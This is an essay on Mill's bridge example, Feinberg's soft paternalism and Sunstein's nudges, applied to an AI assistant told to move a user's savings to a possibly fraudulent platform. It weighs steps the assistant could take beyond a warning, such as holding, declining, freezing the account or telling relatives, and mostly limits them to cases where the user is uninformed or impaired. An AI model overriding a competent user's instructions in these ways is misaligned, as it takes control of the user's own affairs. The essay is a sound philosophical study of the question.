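# Mill's unsafe bridge, soft paternalism and when an AI assistant may do more than warn

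## The bridge example and the steps that lie beyond a warning

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that others have found unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a public officer or any passer-by may "seize him and turn him back, without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one desires and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". But when harm is possible and not certain, Mill thought only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and leave him free to go on. He did not apply this limit to children, people who are delirious, or people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

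Philosophers still use Mill's bridge to ask when one person may protect another from his own choice. The question now applies to AI assistants too. Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to their accounts to move all their savings to an investment platform, and the assistant has information suggesting that the money will disappear. Clearly, the assistant may warn the user. It is harder to say whether it may do more, and the answer depends partly on what entitled Mill's passer-by to grab the man.

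### A person's own good

The seizure needs a defence because the first chapter of Mill's book rules out nearly everything like it. Mill says there that others may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to someone else, and that the person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". If an act would be wise or would make him happier, others may argue with him, plead with him or try to persuade him, but they may not force him or make him suffer for refusing. The rule covers the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, so it binds neighbours as much as governments. It protects only adults with mature faculties.

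The rule leaves a lot of room for advice. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill allowed people to press advice on someone who has not asked for it, provided that the person "himself is the final judge". One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, or may be right in general but wrong about this person.

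The rule protects self-regarding choices, meaning those whose foreseeable harm falls on the chooser and not on others. Taken strictly, there may be no such choices, since people who ruin themselves usually distress somebody. Mill saw this and said he meant conduct affecting only the person himself "directly, and in the first instance". A choice stays protected even if it grieves the chooser's family, but loses that protection if it breaks a definite obligation to a particular person, as when a man's extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his children. Even then, Mill blames him for the broken obligation and not for the extravagance, and would blame him just as much if he had put his family's money into the most prudent investment.

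### Paternalism, soft and hard

Mill did not call any of this paternalism, a word that did not yet exist, as Hausman (2018) notes in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*. It now means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: one party's act or omission interferes with another's liberty or autonomy; the other has not consented; and the first party does it only because they believe it will make the other better off or otherwise serve the other's interests or values.

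The second and third conditions are fairly easy to apply to the savings case. If a user asked the assistant last month to stop any large transfer, the user has consented to the stop. If a bank freezes a transfer purely to avoid paying compensation later, the freeze may still be wrong, but it isn't paternalism, because the bank isn't acting for the customer's good.

Dworkin admits that the condition about interference is awkward. His example is a wife who hides her own sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot take them. It is unclear whether she has limited his liberty, since the pills are hers. An assistant that won't carry out a transfer raises much the same doubt. Some recent writers drop the requirement that paternalism limit freedom. Hausman, adapting an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, describes a student who refuses to help another with a maths problem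 because the other will be better off solving it herself. On his definition this is paternalism, even though it takes away no one's freedom, because the first student has substituted her own judgment for the other's on a matter that belongs to the other.

Suppose, though, that an act clearly does interfere. The next thing to settle is when it is justified, and the best-known division of the answers comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, the third of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law, distinguished two views:

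- Hard paternalism is the view that others may sometimes stop even an informed, voluntary self-regarding choice for the chooser's good.
- Soft paternalism is the view that others may interfere with a self-regarding choice only if it is not voluntary enough, or briefly, to find out whether it is.

A choice is "voluntary enough" when it is free enough of ignorance, pressure and impairment to deserve respect, given what is at stake. A soft paternalist asks whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise.

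Feinberg illustrated the difference with a man who is drunk and badly informed when he agrees to a dangerous proposal. A soft paternalist may block the deal overnight. If the man learns the facts, sobers up and agrees again the next morning, only a hard paternalist can go on stopping him. Dworkin draws a similar contrast with a version of Mill's bridge in which the traveller speaks only Japanese, so the bystander cannot warn him. A soft paternalist would hold the traveller back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him pass, but a hard paternalist may keep hold of him.

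Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism was paternalism in any clear sense. He thought it closer in spirit to Mill's liberalism and kept the name because it was already widely used. He wrote about the state, specifically criminal law, and an assistant is not a legislator. But Mill's passer-by may be a private person, and one can ask whether a choice is voluntary enough no matter who proposes to step in.

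### The other "soft paternalism"

"Soft paternalism" has a different meaning in behavioural economics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013), uses it for government measures that try to improve people's welfare by influencing their choices without imposing material costs on those choices. Examples include product warnings and automatic enrolment in a health insurance plan. Hard paternalism imposes such costs, for example through fines. Sunstein prefers to think of a continuum, and he lists thirteen ways a government might discourage smoking, including a criminal penalty of $500 and a rule that shops must keep cigarettes in an inconspicuous place. He and the economist Richard Thaler call the softer measures nudges, or libertarian paternalism. This sense has spread well beyond academic work. Behavioral Scientist's *Why Not Nudge?*, a book review for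 general readers, treats soft paternalism and libertarian paternalism as the same thing.

Sunstein classifies a measure by how much it burdens the person subject to it, while Feinberg looks at the condition of the person's choice, such as whether it is informed. The bridge example shows that these tests can classify the same act very differently. Seizing a man who doesn't know that the planks are rotten is soft paternalism for Feinberg, but it uses force and momentarily leaves the man no option, so it could hardly pass as a nudge. Automatic enrolment is soft for Sunstein even if nobody has asked what the worker knows or wants. Dworkin doubts that many nudges are paternalistic in the older sense, since a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy. Tuzet (2025) similarly argues that nudges are compatible, with some qualifications, with Mill's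 rule, because they create no obligations or prohibitions.

The mismatch goes beyond the label. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, sorts the current debate into coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists, who favour nudges, and antipaternalists. Feinberg's soft paternalist does not clearly fit any of these camps, because he is willing to use force, but only to stop choices that are not voluntary enough. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, extends the choice-preserving approach to AI, discussing AI "choice engines" that would help consumers overcome poor information and behavioural biases while keeping a high degree of freedom of choice. From here on, "soft paternalism" has Feinberg's meaning, and "nudges" are measures that leave a choice open and easy to make.

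### What an assistant can do

Mill's passer-by could shout a warning or grab the person crossing. An assistant with access to a user's accounts has more options, ranging roughly from weaker to stronger.

1. It can warn: state the danger and then do as the user asked. Mill put the label on a bottle of poison in this class, and thought the law could require it without violating anyone's liberty, since no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous.
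2. It can ask whether the user understands the danger. If it won't send the money until it has an answer, the question already includes a short delay.
3. It can hold the transfer. A hold is a temporary stop that lasts only until it is known whether the choice is voluntary enough. The assistant might leave the money where it is until the user has read a regulator's notice, or until the next morning.
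4. It can decline. The assistant will not make the transfer, but the user can still make it through the bank's own app or by phoning the bank.
5. It can block the transfer or reverse it, by freezing the account so that the user's own attempts fail too, or by recalling money that has already gone.
6. It can tell another person, such as a relative or the bank's fraud department.

Anything stronger than stating the danger goes beyond a warning. Asking the user a question does so only if the transfer waits for the reply. Ordering the steps by severity is also only a rule of thumb. A month-long hold may harm the user more than a refusal, which at least lets them go elsewhere at once, and some people would much rather have their account frozen than have someone phone their brother.

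How many of these steps an assistant can take with a user's money today depends on the bank. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes AI that can pay bills, move money and make financial decisions for users. But according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the biggest American banks let outside AI agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. An outside agent at one of those banks could warn about a transfer or decline to help with it, but it could not make one unaided, so it would have less to hold or reverse. The savings case therefore assumes either a bank with looser rules or the bank's own assistant.

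The last step on the list already exists in another setting. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* that OpenAI added an optional feature to its chatbot this year for people at risk of suicide. The user names someone they trust, and the chatbot can contact that person if the user is in distress. A user who has set this up has agreed to the contact beforehand, at least in general terms, so it differs from a call the user never agreed to.

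### The savings case in five variants

In every version of the case, the user is an adult and the savings are theirs alone. Nobody depends on the money and the user owes none of it, so the choice counts as self-regarding by Mill's test. The user has given the assistant permission to make transfers and has clearly told it to move all the savings to the platform. If the transfer goes badly, the user may never get the money back. The versions differ in what the user knows, the user's state of mind, and who else is involved.

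(A) The platform is on a financial regulator's fraud list, and the user does not know. They take it for an ordinary investment firm.

(B) The investment is lawful and very risky. The user can describe the risk accurately, including the chance of losing everything, and wants to go ahead.

(C) The user is drunk or in a manic state, a period of abnormally high mood and energy that can badly distort judgment. The platform doesn't have to be faulty.

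(D) The platform is on the fraud list, and the user has heard the warning but does not believe it. Perhaps they think the regulator has made a mistake, or that the list exists to protect the big banks from competition.

(E) A caller is pressing the user to act at once, saying that the offer closes within the hour and there is no time to check anything.

The first three cases are fairly close to ones in Mill's passage. The user in (A) resembles the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, except that there is normally time to warn the user. The user in (B) resembles the man who knows about the danger and has his own motive for risking it, and the user in (C) is close to Mill's exception for people who are delirious or too excited to reflect. Mill's passage doesn't cover the other two cases, which would correspond to a traveller who hears the warning and thinks it is nonsense, and a traveller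 with someone beside him urging him to cross.

(A) and (D), and quite possibly (E), are further complicated because another person is trying to cheat the user. Feinberg kept such two-party cases apart from those in which someone simply endangers himself, because the law can act against the second party, for example by prosecuting a fraudster, without restricting the victim's liberty. The assistant usually has no such power over the platform or the caller, so it can stop the fraud only by interfering with an instruction from the person it is trying to protect.

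## Mill's view that force is for certain danger and no time to warn

Mill introduces the bridge while discussing the sale of poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, which applies his rule to practical cases. The discussion leads him to ask how far the authorities may go to prevent crimes and accidents. He distrusts this power because almost any freedom makes some offence easier to commit, so a government could cite prevention as a reason to restrict nearly anything. The bridge is his example of an accident that people may prevent by force, under several conditions.

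### A certain danger and no time

Someone must have "ascertained" that the bridge is unsafe, and a passer-by's dislike of the look of the planks is not enough. Although an unsafe bridge might still bear one man's weight, Mill seems to have in mind one that will give way, because his next sentence contrasts the example with cases where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief". Riley (1998) reads Mill this way in *Mill on Liberty*, arguing that turning the man back does not take away any of his liberty because his attempt to cross would certainly end in an accident.

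Mill also requires that there be no time to warn the man, which is odd. If seizing him involves no "real infringement of his liberty", the passer-by should be free to grab him and explain afterwards, even when there was time to shout a warning.

One reply is that force is bad even when it takes away no liberty. Mill says in the same chapter that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil". Ten's *Mill on Liberty* (1980) quotes a similar remark from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, that being stopped from doing what one is inclined to do is always irksome and tends to starve some faculty of mind or body. So a shout is better than a grab if either would keep the man out of the river. This is true, but it only explains why Mill would prefer the gentler method, not why he allows force only when there is no time to warn.

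A better answer is that the lack of time entitles the passer-by to act on a guess about what the man wants. Mill states flatly that the man "does not desire to fall into the river", but nobody has asked him. The passer-by is guessing from what nearly everyone wants, and he could be wrong, since the man may have come to the bridge to die. If there is time, the passer-by can check by warning him, which does almost no harm. The man will turn back by himself if he didn't know about the danger, and he can say so if he did. If there is no time, the passer-by must either act on the guess or let the man walk on. The guess is very probably right, and letting him walk on may kill him, so it is reasonable to act.

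This also determines when the passer-by should let go. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes the seizure as a temporary restriction that the man's ignorance justifies, and a few words can remove that ignorance. According to Ten, if the man hears the explanation and condemns the interference, the original seizure was still right, provided the passer-by did not know that the man would object, but any further interference would be wrong.

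Mill's two conditions produce four possible cases, and he gives a clear answer in only two of them.

| | Time to warn | No time to warn |
|---|---|---|
| **The man will certainly fall** | Mill implies a warning, but does not say what to do if the man ignores it | Seize him |
| **The man may fall** | Warn him and leave him free | Mill does not say |

Mill's readers disagree about whether to stop a man who is certain to fall but keeps walking after he hears the warning. Ten would let him go, while Riley thinks Mill was inclined to stop him. Riley notes that Mill makes no allowance for a suicidal crosser, and suggests that Mill may have assumed such a person must be delirious or overwrought. He adds that Mill protects liberty so that people can develop themselves, which they can't do if they die. But Riley also cites "Utility of Religion", an essay in which Mill imagines people at the end of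 a long and happy life who "would gladly lie down and take their eternal rest". These people don't seem delirious, and Riley concedes that the point is ambiguous.

In the other unsettled case, the bridge is merely risky and the man is about to step onto it. Mill says he should only be warned, but there is no time to warn him. Riley would let others seize him briefly to give the warning, since they may have no other way to learn what he knows. This seems a fair extension of Mill's view, because Mill forbids others to prevent the man by force from taking the risk, and someone who holds his arm just long enough to warn him has only delayed him.

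### Why a mere risk earns only a warning

Mill stops at a warning because, he thinks, only the man himself can judge "the sufficiency of the motive" for taking the risk. Some arithmetic, which is not Mill's own, makes this reasoning easier to see. Let *V* be what crossing is worth to the man, *p* the chance that he falls, and *L* what he would lose by falling. Crossing is worth it to him only if *V* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *V* ranges from 1 to 100, depending on who is crossing and why. A slightly shorter walk home might be worth 3, and a last chance to see a dying friend might be worth 95.

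If the bridge is certain to collapse, *p* is 1 and the expected loss is 1,000. Any *V* between 1 and 100 is far smaller, so an onlooker who knows nothing about the man can infer that crossing isn't worth it to him.

Now suppose the chance of falling is 2 in 100, so the expected loss drops to 20. The man with the dying friend has good reason to cross and the man taking the shortcut does not, but an onlooker on the riverbank can't tell them apart. If *V* were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, crossing would be worth it for 80 people in every 100, and an onlooker who stopped everybody would be wrong about those 80. A warning works much better because it gives each man the one number he lacks, *p*, and lets him weigh the risk against a *V* that only he knows.

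The same figures raise a difficulty for Mill. If nobody's *V* is above 100, crossing isn't worth it for anyone once the chance of falling reaches 1 in 10, because the expected loss is then already 100. The onlooker doesn't need to be certain of a fall to know this, so it's unclear why Mill should insist on certainty.

The onlooker had to supply the limit of 100, but people are bad at estimating how much others value things. Ten makes this point against people who defend compulsory seat belts as a trivial imposition but accept that mountaineering may be worth its dangers. Ten replies that many drivers who leave their belts off would reject the comparison, because they mind wearing a belt far more than those people suppose. Outsiders admire climbers and people who sail alone round the world, so they assume that the danger brings them great benefits. When outsiders disapprove of an activity,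 they tend to assume that it brings little benefit to the person doing it, and so they set that person's *V* by their own tastes.

If a man is certain to fall, we don't need to set *V* at all. He never reaches the other side, so he never gets what he was crossing for, however much he wants it. A more careful version of the sum accounts for this by counting the crossing as worth it only if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *L*. The change hardly matters for the 2-in-100 bridge, where *V* must now exceed about 20.4 instead of 20. But when *p* is 1, the left-hand side is zero whatever *V* is.

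No real bridge has a *p* of exactly 1, and Mill can hardly have meant that nobody may ever be seized, so practical certainty is enough. If the chance of falling is 99 in 100, the more careful sum requires a *V* above 99,000, which is ninety-nine times what the man would lose by falling. An onlooker can be fairly confident that a stranger out for a walk has no motive that strong. But he still has to assume that the man would regard falling as a loss, and someone who wants to drown would not. So even at a certainly fatal bridge, the onlooker is inferring what another person wants, and he should check when he can.

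### Children, delirium and absorption

Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty" in his sentence about danger that is not certain. So a passer-by may pull a child back from a bridge that would probably have held. These exceptions follow from Mill's reason for deferring to the ordinary adult, who knows what crossing is worth to him and can weigh it against the danger. A delirious man may be unable to do this, in which case telling him the odds won't help.

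According to Ten, every exception Mill makes involves both a defect in how the person decides and a bad result if nobody steps in. Ten describes three kinds of defect. The person may lack relevant knowledge, like the man at the bridge, or may lack control because of grief, severe strain or an addictive drug. The person may also be under undue influence, which includes coercion and sometimes the pressure of money or custom. Ten mentions duellists who accepted a challenge only because they feared being called cowards. A legal ban on duelling gave them an honourable excuse not to fight.

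"Absorption" is the easiest word on Mill's list to stretch. It could apply to a healthy adult who is deep in conversation and hasn't noticed the sign. Read loosely, it could apply to most people most of the time, since few of us routinely make full use of our reflecting faculty, and the exception would then leave little of the rule. Riley argues for a much less demanding standard. The person needs to be aware of what people commonly believe about the consequences of the act, as any competent adult would want to be, and may still make many mistakes after that. Riley warns that stricter criteria would allow hard paternalism under another name. His reading fits a book that leaves ordinary people in charge of their own affairs. Everyday absorption also tends to end when somebody speaks, so a warning that gets the man's attention usually removes the grounds for the exception too.

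### Labels, certificates and registers

After the bridge example, Mill returns to poisons and says that "similar considerations" can separate acceptable regulations from unacceptable ones. He defends the compulsory label by arguing that no buyer can wish not to know about the poison, which is the same sort of inference as the one about the river. It holds for practically everyone, and a buyer who already knew loses nothing by reading the label. Gerald Dworkin says much the same about making sure that borrowers learn a loan's true interest rate. Anyone who objected would have to claim a liberty to borrow in ignorance, which he thinks stretches the idea of liberty beyond good sense.

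Mill rejects a rule that every buyer of poison must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He also opposes taxing alcohol to discourage drinking, because the tax amounts to a ban for people who can't afford the higher price and penalizes everyone else for having a particular taste. He opposes limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation because he thinks this treats the labouring classes as children, and he associates such measures with "despotic, or what is called paternal, government". Mill therefore objects to deliberately making a purchase harder for the buyer's own good, even when the purchase stays legal.

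Mill does favour a register of poison sales. The seller might have to record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's answer when asked what the poison is for. If the buyer has no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Mill proposes the register as a precaution against murder, since it makes it hard to poison someone else without detection and barely inconveniences anybody with an honest use. A modern reader may take the question about purpose for a precaution against suicide, but Mill doesn't offer the register as a way of protecting buyers from themselves.

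Mill's comparison with contracts comes closer to protecting the person who makes the choice. The law requires signatures and witnesses so that, if a dispute arises, there will be evidence that the parties really made the agreement and that nothing in the circumstances made it invalid. Mill calls this "preappointed evidence", a term he takes from Jeremy Bentham. An assistant that kept a record of its warning and the user's reply would be collecting similar evidence, with very little inconvenience to the user.

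### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill's defence of the seizure depends on the claim that "liberty consists in doing what one desires". Later in the chapter he says that the law is right to treat a man's sale of himself as a slave as void. But if the man is sober, understands the terms and truly wants the bargain, respect for his liberty in this sense seems to require everyone to let the sale stand.

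Mill respects a person's voluntary choices because they are evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable, and because his good is usually best served by letting him pursue it in his own way. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up every later choice in a single act. His remaining a slave is then no evidence that he finds it endurable, because he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free".

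Liberty here is a continuing power to choose, and a man can destroy it by doing exactly what he desires. So the definition Mill gives at the bridge cannot be his whole account of liberty. But the bridge argument needs only the weaker claim that a man loses little liberty when others stop him from taking a step he would not take if he knew the facts. That seems true on either conception of liberty.

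According to Riley, Feinberg thought the refusal to enforce a slavery contract was paternalistic in spirit. Riley and Ten both try to treat it instead as preventing harm to someone else. Ten imagines a man who sells himself, comes to detest his condition after a few years, and refuses to obey. If the slave-holder can then go to court, the law will be helping one person to harm another who no longer consents. On this argument, a contract might be enforceable if it came up for renewal often and limited what the master could demand. No one would stop a man from serving another for life, as long as he kept choosing to. Riley argues that a society that recognised voluntary slavery could no longer tell willing slaves from unwilling ones. Both arguments are sensible, and either would let Mill keep his rule intact, but neither is quite Mill's own, which is about what the man does to his own freedom.

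The slavery case supports protecting someone's savings less than it may appear to. Mill refuses to enforce the contract, but he does not suggest seizing the man on his way to sign it. He also says that agreements about "money or money's worth" are perhaps the only ones people should never be free to withdraw from. Someone who loses all their savings may have far fewer options, but they have not handed their future choices to another person. Irreversibility alone would not make a transfer the kind of act Mill had in mind.

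### What kind of opponent of paternalism Mill was

Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, holds that Mill meant to assert an "absolute ban on paternalism". He calls Feinberg's position a "very severe hedging" of that ban and thinks that Mill's own principle, on its best interpretation, is more appealing. Riley also attributes an absolute ban to Mill, but considers it compatible with soft paternalism as long as the test of a competent choice is minimal. He thinks such a doctrine is better described as a form of anti-paternalism. Ten says that Mill accepted "weak" paternalism and rejected "strong" paternalism, a distinction very close to the one between soft and hard paternalism.

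Much of this disagreement is about what "paternalism" means. Mill allowed some paternalism if the term covers seizing a man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. If it doesn't, because the man never wanted to fall, Mill can ban paternalism absolutely and still let the passer-by seize him. The definition used here covers the seizure, so Ten's description fits better. That doesn't necessarily mean Mill held Feinberg's whole doctrine. Feinberg later based a general presumption on what most people want, whereas Mill relied on that kind of inference only in one emergency and for a few precautions such as labels.

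Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, calls the soft reading the "orthodox view" and accepts that the bridge example supports it. But he suspects that scholars have made Mill seem more consistent than he was. The soft reading appeals to them partly because soft paternalism looks so uncontroversial, and partly because they want a classic writer to be consistent. He thinks the slavery contract is one of the passages that should trouble them. He notes that some commentators have found so little agreement between *On Liberty* and Mill's other works that they speak of two Mills.

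Those other works are the main evidence for a more interventionist Mill. In *Mill and Paternalism*, Claeys argues that *Principles of Political Economy* and the writings on Ireland, India and land reform give the state a much larger role than *On Liberty* seems to allow. Claeys presents Mill as strongly committed to population control, popular education and the leadership of intellectual elites, though still hostile to dependency. In *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, Cohen-Almagor finds a large gap between Mill's general statements about liberty and his views on particular subjects. He calls the result "elastic paternalism", which includes compulsory education, birth control, the prevention of unripe marriages and the discouragement of divorce by mutual consent.

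These examples show that Mill wanted an active state, but they are weaker evidence that he would stop a competent adult for that adult's own good. In *On Liberty* he defends compulsory education as something parents owe their children, and calls it a "moral crime" against the child to have one without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it. He defends laws against marriage without the means to support a family because they prevent injury to others. His hesitations about divorce in the same chapter concern the children and promises that one spouse has relied on. Cohen-Almagor himself reports that in *Principles of Political Economy* Mill distinguished commands from advice and information, and confined commands to a much narrower field. Ten adds that when Mill says that uneducated people are poor judges of education, he concludes that the government should provide services which adults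 are free to use or ignore. Historians of Mill's politics should take Claeys's evidence seriously, but it changes rather little for someone deciding whether to hold on to a man at a bridge.

### Mill on the savings case

In (A), the regulator's listing, which the user doesn't know about, comes close to an ascertained danger. Regulators make mistakes, as bridge inspectors do. The user doesn't want to hand their savings to a fraudster any more than the man wants to fall in the river. But there is usually time for a warning, because the money stays put until the assistant sends it. Mill would therefore expect the assistant to tell the user about the listing and give them a chance to take it in. His case for acting first applies only when a warning would come too late. If the user schedules the transfer for 3 a.m. and goes to bed, and the regulator lists the platform at 2 a.m., the assistant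 may hold the money until the user wakes up and hears the news. Once the user knows the facts, the reason for the hold no longer applies, whatever they decide.

In (B), the user understands the risk of a lawful investment, so Mill's view allows the assistant to repeat the warning and argue as hard as it likes, but not to use any power over the account to prevent the transfer. Only the user can say what the chance of a large gain is worth to them. The warning matters more because all their savings are at stake, but that does not give the assistant any better knowledge of their motive. Whether the assistant must carry out the instruction is a separate question, because Mill also lets people keep their distance from conduct they think foolish.

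In (C), the user is drunk or manic, and Mill's exception applies if the condition is bad enough to prevent proper reflection. The assistant may then hold back even an ordinary, risky investment, since Mill would protect people in this state from a mere danger. He says elsewhere in the chapter that drunkenness is not usually a fit subject for the law, so the drinking itself is the user's own business, and the exception depends on whether they can think properly about the transfer. Two glasses of wine with dinner would not normally be enough. A drunk user will probably be able to decide by morning, and the hold should end then. Mania can last for weeks, and Mill gives no guidance on how long others may restrain a manic person or how a passer-by can tell mania from high spirits.

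## Feinberg's view that people may be protected only from choices not their own

Mill did not say how confused, misinformed or overwrought someone must be before others may stop him, or how long they may keep stopping him. Feinberg took up both questions in *Harm to Self*. He begins with a right that he thinks every competent adult has over their own life, asks which choices exercise that right, and lets others interfere only with those that don't.

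### Personal sovereignty

In *Legal Paternalism*, an article he later rewrote for the book, Feinberg (1971) noticed how often Mill described the individual with political words like "independence", "dominion" and "sovereignty", which countries use to defend their borders. These words are odd coming from a writer who claimed to make no use of abstract rights, but Feinberg admitted that he preferred this side of Mill.

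*Harm to Self* compares each person's domain to a country's territory. The domain contains the person's body, privacy, land and belongings, and at least the critical decisions about how to live, such as which career to follow and whom to marry. Inside it, as long as the effects fall mainly on the person, their consent is necessary and sufficient. A surgeon may not sterilise a patient without consent. If the patient voluntarily asks for the operation and the surgeon is willing, the state may not forbid the operation on the ground that it is unwise. A person's savings are among their belongings, so what they do with them also falls inside the domain.

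Feinberg understands sovereignty as all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, and so does a squadron of foreign fighter jets over its capital, though the jets are a more serious matter. He therefore rejects the familiar compromise that a small intrusion, such as a seat-belt law, is acceptable because it restricts freedom so little and saves so many lives. He thinks liberals who want to keep such laws would do better to redraw the limits of personal sovereignty so that it covers only the critical decisions.

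Respecting this right usually doesn't conflict with doing a person good, since most adults look after their own interests better than a stranger would. When the two do conflict, Feinberg puts the right first, rather than putting the person's good first or weighing the two case by case. Even if someone rashly endangers his life, "it belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg asks readers who doubt this to imagine being stopped themselves. They would be glad to have a factual mistake corrected, but they would not want someone else's view of what is worth doing with their lives forced on them. A person can also regret a choice later without wishing that someone had prevented it.

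Feinberg treats freedom, in the sense of open options, as one good among many, like health or money, and holds that a sovereign person may trade some of it away. So in the savings case, an assistant can't justify blocking the transfer as a way to protect the user's freedom, even though a user who loses everything will have far fewer options afterwards. Stopping them to keep their options open violates their sovereignty as much as stopping them to protect their health.

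Feinberg calls this a presumptive case and doesn't claim to have proved it. He addresses it to people who recognise in themselves the indignation behind "that's my business, not yours". Most people probably do, at least about their own affairs. He has so far given people who have never felt it little reason to agree with him.

### Choices that are no one's

Feinberg can treat sovereignty as absolute and still allow someone to seize the man at the bridge, because he thinks the right protects a person's choices and that not everything a person sets out to do is really chosen. He imagines a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs, flies into a sudden frenzy and picks up a butcher's knife to use on himself. Someone who takes the knife away does not defeat the man's will, because the frenzy is not his will. Feinberg describes nonvoluntary choices as "the genuine choices of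 no one at all", so protecting a man from them is much like protecting him from a stranger.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp once concluded that soft paternalism and the principle against harming others are the same. Feinberg thinks this goes too far, because when a man alone on a bridge endangers himself by mistake, there is no one else to arrest. He thinks soft paternalism can justify voiding a contract or issuing a temporary restraining order, but never punishing people, or threatening them with prison, for endangering themselves without meaning to.

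Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls the phrase about "no one at all" an exaggeration. He describes a driver who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The decision is hasty, but it may be entirely in character, and the driver may be proud of being that sort of person. If somebody takes his keys, he may sincerely protest that it's his life. Feinberg can accept part of this. He says that some people settled long ago on a life of impulse and risk, and that their reckless acts are voluntary because they express what these people value. But a man can also identify with a choice he makes while badly drunk, and it seems wrong to say that such a choice belongs to nobody. Feinberg only needs to say that the choice represents the man less faithfully than the one he would make sober, and so has a weaker claim on other people's respect.

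### What makes a choice less than voluntary

Feinberg thinks of voluntariness as a scale. At the bottom are things that happen to someone, such as being knocked over, and acts that turn out to be something quite different from what the person meant. At the top is a perfectly voluntary choice, which he describes by listing everything that could spoil it. The main items are these:

- Coercion. The person is choosing the lesser of two evils because of a threat or a natural danger, or is giving way to a hard bargainer in a much stronger position.
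- Ignorance or mistake, whether about the circumstances or about the likely consequences of each option.
- Impairment. This includes infancy, insanity and severe intellectual disability, and also temporary conditions such as drunkenness.
- Distorting emotion, such as rage, depression, mania or extreme nervousness. Feinberg lists pain and fatigue beside these.
- Haste, whether the person acts on impulse or under severe pressure of time.

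He adds subtler forms of manipulation, such as hypnotic suggestion. Hardly anybody has ever made an important choice free of all these things, and Feinberg doesn't require it. Most of the items also have exceptions. A headache may undermine someone's consent to a complicated contract, but hardly their decision to take an aspirin. A person can decide in anger, and quite voluntarily, to stop doing favours for someone who wronged them. Boxing judges can decide voluntarily even though they must do so within sixty seconds.

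Everyone who takes a risk is ignorant of how it will turn out. Feinberg points out that if a false prediction made a choice nonvoluntary, every losing gambler would be the victim of a theft. The test is whether the person knows what risk they are taking. He imagines someone who sails an iceboat on a frozen lake in early April. If the sailor believes that the chance of breaking through is 1 per cent, and it is really more like 99 per cent, he doesn't take the larger risk voluntarily. But if he knows that he has no idea how thick the ice is, and that thaws begin at that time of year, his ignorance is part of the risk he has accepted, and Feinberg is inclined to call the choice voluntary enough. Someone who knows more about the ice may then stop him only to tell him what they know.

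The remaining problem is how voluntary a choice must be to count as the person's own. Aristotle's definition of a voluntary act sets the standard too low for this purpose, because it covers people who act under a tyrant's threats, drunkards, small children and even animals. His stricter notion, deliberate choice, requires time, information and a clear head. Feinberg used that notion in 1971 but later gave it up, because so few choices would qualify that soft paternalists could interfere nearly as often as hard ones. In *Harm to Self*, the required degree of voluntariness varies with the circumstances.

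### How much is enough

Feinberg gives three rules of thumb for deciding how voluntary a choice must be (pages 118 to 124). One is that the riskier the conduct, the more voluntary it must be, where risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, you may tell him, but you may not grab his arm. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, you must step in and find out whether he knows. If a drunk man is about to jump into a pond that is shallow, safe and much colder than he thinks, you can mention the cold. If the water is a stream deep enough to drown in, you should question him closely before you let him go on. Feinberg would also require less voluntariness for a 20 per cent chance of serious injury than for a 50 per cent chance.

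The standard also rises when the harm would be hard to undo. People can often recover from a loss or an illness, which limits the damage done by wrongly judging that they knew what they were doing. If the harm is permanent, nobody can correct that mistake. The two rules can support different standards for the same choice. Death is always final, but it harms some people less than others, so Feinberg would apply a lower standard to an aged patient in terrible and incurable pain who chooses to die than to a depressed young person. The standard still wouldn't fall very far, because death can't be undone.

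Feinberg's example of a man who wants to take heroin shows what a high standard of voluntariness requires. At first the man thinks heroin is addictive in the way caffeine is, so that he can stay on a steady dose for life. Because he is mistaken about the facts, his choice isn't voluntary enough. Then he learns the truth and still wants the drug. He may still have only a "dim cognitive awareness" of the danger, so Feinberg suggests that he talk to advanced addicts or to people who have tried to quit. If he fully understands the danger and hasn't changed his mind, his choice is voluntary even by this high standard. A determined person can therefore always meet the standard, which would not be true if the aim were simply to keep people off heroin.

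The last rule is that the standard for voluntariness depends on the setting and on why we are asking. Feinberg describes a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence and can cut it to ten by spending a year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with the choices of free people, his agreement looks forced. But if we take the prison as given, his agreement may be as voluntary as anything he does there, provided nobody has drugged him, threatened him with a beating or lied to him about the danger.

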